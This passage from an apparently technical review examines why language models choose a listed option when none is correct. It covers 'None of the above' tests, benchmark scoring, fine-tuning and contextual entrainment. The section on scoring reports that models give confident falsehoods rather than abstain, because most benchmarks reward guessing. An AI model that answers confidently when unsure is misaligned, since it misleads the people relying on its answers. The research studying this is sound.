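Wang, Zhao and colleagues ran this test on seven models in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024). (MCQA stands for multiple-choice question answering.) They used questions from MMLU and from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and kept only those that a model answered correctly in every option order. They then replaced the right option with "None of the above", which GPT-4o chose for 60.3% of the MMLU questions and Llama 3 70B for only 22.6%.

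Their explanation is that models rank the options and return the least wrong one. Ranking can achieve a perfect score if the right option is always listed, but it fails when every option is wrong because the model still returns the one it ranks highest.

Wang and colleagues also asked about each option in a separate yes-or-no question. Llama 3 70B accepted 97.2% of the right options but failed to reject 58.3% of the wrong ones. This looks like the positive bias that Kim and colleagues attribute to image-text pairs, but Llama 3 70B is text-only.

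The yes-or-no results also weaken the case for ranking, because a model asked about a single option has nothing to rank it against. We can use these results to estimate how often a model would reject all three wrong options if it judged each separately and its mistakes were independent. The figures are for MMLU, without worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Rejected a wrong option on its own | Estimated rejection of all three | Chose "None of the above" |
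|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 39% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.9% | 29% | 43.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.5% | 32% | 23.7% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 58.8% | 20% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 52.5% | 14% | 17.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.7% | 8% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41.7% | 7% | 22.6% |

Every model except GPT-3.5 chose "None of the above" more often than estimated. These models' tendency to accept wrong options one at a time could therefore explain the failures without any ranking. But a model's mistakes on the same question probably aren't independent. The more they coincide, the closer the estimate gets to the first column, so ranking could still cause some of the failures.

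Two other results from Wang and colleagues are weaker evidence than they seem. When open models accepted a wrong option, their average confidence was 84% to 99% as high as when they accepted a right one. But both averages cover only options that the models had accepted, so some similarity was inevitable. In another test, the researchers took questions that a model had answered incorrectly and replaced its chosen option with meaningless text. The model then picked the right answer 31% to 58% of the time. Guessing among the three remaining options would be right 33% of the time.

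Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining and instruction tuning teach models to pick the best option without treating it as the only correct one. They didn't compare stages of training, so their explanation is a conjecture.

Unlike image-text training or alignment training, ranking predicts that when researchers delete the right option, the model will choose whichever option it previously ranked second. The test by Góral and colleagues counts against this prediction, because GPT-4o mini showed almost no preference for the closer wrong sum.

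### Exams that give no credit for abstaining

A model may also learn from tests that rejecting a question never earns points. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models keep producing confident falsehoods partly because most evaluations reward guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero.

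Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so the scores can influence a model's behaviour even if the model never trains on the benchmark.

This argument doesn't apply directly to label sets, because "none of the above" can be the right answer and earn full credit. If r is the probability that every listed label is wrong, rejecting the list earns r points on average, so the model should reject it when r is greater than p. But if every practice question has a right option, r is always zero, and practice doesn't reward the model for learning to estimate it.

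Exam questions seem to rarely have "None of the above" as the right answer. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, found that only 352 of MMLU's 14,042 questions (2.5%) offered it as an option. It would be the right answer in only some of those.

A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, includes an experiment on the incentive. Four models answered 4,326 short factual questions, either normally or with a safeguard that had the model answer twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The safeguard reduced errors for all four models but also lowered their accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its score with one point deducted for each wrong answer rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer would therefore reject the safeguard if they looked only at accuracy but adopt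 it if they used the penalty. The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but not that it made the models reluctant to abstain.

When the prompts stated how much credit abstaining would earn, the models abstained more as that credit increased. Kim and Jung saw almost no such effect, but their penalties always made guessing worthwhile when the chance of being right was above 0.33, while in the factual test that threshold went up to 0.9. Models were also unsure more often on the factual questions than on maths questions they could reliably solve. Still, at the two highest thresholds in the factual test, all four models would have scored better by always abstaining.

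This explanation overlaps with the alignment explanation. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to RLHF and DPO, on the grounds that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. If so, preference training would be one way the incentive reaches the model. Kalai and colleagues also reproduce charts showing that GPT-4's confidence in options A to D matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. This fits Moon's finding that preference training increases overconfidence, but the charts don't show what GPT-4 does when the correct option is missing.

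Tam and colleagues tested more directly whether practice questions matter. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct on multiple-choice questions, with or without "None of the above" among the options. They trained one copy to imitate correct answers and another, using DPO, to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones.

| Training | Ordinary questions | "None of the above" is right | "None of the above" is wrong |
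|---|---|---|---|
| Without "None of the above" | 63.2% | 28.5% | 64.1% |
| With it, imitation | 62.5% | 49.5% | 55.0% |
| With it, DPO | 63.6% | 57.7% | 54.7% |

Training with the option roughly doubled accuracy on questions where the option was right, but accuracy fell by more than nine points where it was wrong. The models had become more likely to choose the option, even when they shouldn't. Tam and colleagues explain that the first copy had an advantage when the option was wrong because it avoided the option, and so was effectively choosing from three answers instead of four.

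The comparison is a small version of the experiment with an ordinary copy and a rejection copy, but it started from a model that had already had alignment training. It shows that examples of rejection can reduce reluctance, but it doesn't show that a lack of them caused it. The DPO result also isn't evidence about human preferences, because an answer key determined which answer in each pair was better.

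If exam practice is the cause, models should make more invalid choices when the same labels appear in an exam question than when they appear in an everyday request. Researchers could compare "Which of the following is shown, if any?" with "Put this photo in the right folder, if there is one." Both prompts allow for no match, so they differ only in style.

### Copying words from the prompt

Listing "bagel" might make a model more likely to write "bagel" whatever the list is for. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that words in a prompt become more probable in the output, even random words unrelated to the question. The paper calls this *contextual entrainment*. It tested GPT-2 XL, an old text-only base model, and four Llama models, including Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Copying therefore doesn't seem to require image-text pairs or alignment training.

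*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the effect as a change in log-probability. If q is the question, c is the added text and w is a word in that text, the change is

Δ = log p(w | c, q) − log p(w | q).

A positive Δ means that adding the text made the word more likely. Suppose a model without a list gives "donut" a probability of 60% and "bagel" 5%, a ratio of 12. A list that includes only "bagel" would make it the more likely answer only if it raised the log-probability of "bagel" relative to "donut" by more than ln 12 ≈ 2.5. If the list included both words and raised their log-probabilities equally, "donut" would stay ahead. That would fit the improvement Kim and colleagues saw when they added a model's own suggestions to the list.

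Copying can explain why a model doesn't name an unlisted category, but it has trouble explaining why models avoid a rejection option that is also in the prompt. Copying should make "None of the above" more likely, just as it does "bagel". It explains even less when the model answers with a letter, because the prompt contains the letters for both the wrong options and "None of the above".

A related possibility is that the model favours some labels regardless of the input, a tendency called a *label prior*. This can apply to rejection options too. Tam and colleagues varied the wording of the rejection option and found that Llama 8B Instruct scored 13.4% with "Answer not found" and 32.3% with "None of the above". GPT-4o mini scored 37.6% with "Answer not found" and 49.4% with a phrase stating that none of the options was correct. These phrases mean much the same in a multiple-choice question,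 so at least part of a model's apparent avoidance of rejection options can come from a low prior for particular words.

To measure a label prior, researchers could leave the input blank and record how often the model chooses each label. To test copying, they could mention "donut" in an unrelated sentence while keeping it off the list of labels. If copying matters, the model should then answer "donut" more often when shown a donut. If the model avoids "donut" only because it isn't on the list, the unrelated mention shouldn't change how often it gives that answer.

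### The same mistake in people

People also find questions harder when "None of the above" is the right answer. Tam and colleagues cite an earlier study in which this lowered students' average score from 61.4% to 41.8%. They also cite research showing that eyewitnesses tend to pick someone from a line-up when they should pick nobody. If people often make this mistake, a language model might learn it from human-written text.

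Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on MMLU questions, having them reason step by step before choosing a letter. Average accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary questions, 35.0% when "None of the above" replaced the right option, and 67.4% when it replaced a wrong one. Accuracy therefore fell much more when "None of the above" was the correct answer than when it was a wrong one.

| Model | Ordinary questions | "None of the above" is right |
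|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.9% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.1% | 53.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2% | 20.6% |

The models' average fell by 39 points, about twice as much as the students' average. The two groups answered different questions, so this doesn't show that models are twice as prone to the mistake.

The largest drops were in business ethics (66.3%) and human aging (61.3%), while college mathematics fell by 18% and high-school mathematics by 20%. (The paper's abstract gives smaller drops, 48.1% for business ethics and 14.6% for mathematical reasoning, but in the same order.) Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can work out the answer to a maths problem and then see that it isn't listed. In business ethics, it has to judge whether each option is good enough. The difference fits this explanation, but wrong options in ethics are also more likely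 to be partly right.

Their method for choosing questions probably left some of these defensible options in. They used GPT-4o to decide whether a question would still have no right answer after the replacement. On a sample of 200 questions, people agreed with its decisions only 72.4% of the time. The paper also reports a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.82. The two figures can't both be correct for the same decisions, because kappa can't be higher than the uncorrected agreement.

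Similar mistakes in people and models don't show that models learned them from people. Students may guess when they don't know the answer, and a model may fail for an unrelated reason. People also rarely made the mistake in KNOW-NO.

Researchers could test whether the mistake comes from human text by giving people and base models the same questions and comparing their errors item by item. If it does, base models should already make the mistake, and mostly on the items that mislead people. Results from the 28 models can't show this because none was a base model.

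### What each explanation predicts

Testing base models would be the most useful check, but the few in Góral and colleagues' study gave inconsistent results. Existing comparisons of short and long lists are also weak evidence, because they change the categories or the answer format along with the length.

Each prediction below is for the case where only that explanation applies. "Present" and "absent" refer to invalid forced choices that a failure to recognise the input can't explain.

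| Explanation | Base models (text-only) | Text-only models after alignment training | Prompt wording | Longer lists | What researchers have checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text pairs | Absent | Absent | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Text-only models show the behaviour, so this can't be the only source |
| Alignment training | Absent | Present | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Comparisons before and after training give mixed results |
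| The list seems to promise a right answer | Present if the model understands the request | Present | A believable warning should remove it | More invalid choices if a long list seems more complete | Warnings help, but many failures remain |
| The model picks the least wrong option | Present | Present | Little effect unless it makes the model judge each option | More invalid choices only if the added labels fit better | Models often accept wrong options one at a time; the prediction about the second choice is untested |
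| Exam practice and scoring | Weak unless pretraining included many exam questions | Present | Less of it in everyday requests | Most of it with lists of the usual exam length | Practice with rejection reduces it; the effect of everyday wording is untested |
| Copying from the prompt | Present | Present | Mentioning the missing label anywhere should help | More invalid choices, because more wrong labels become likelier | Copying occurs in text-only base models; its effect on label sets is untested |
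| Habits learned from human text | Present | Present | Wording that helps people should help models | The same effect as in people | People and models both do worse, but not on the same questions |
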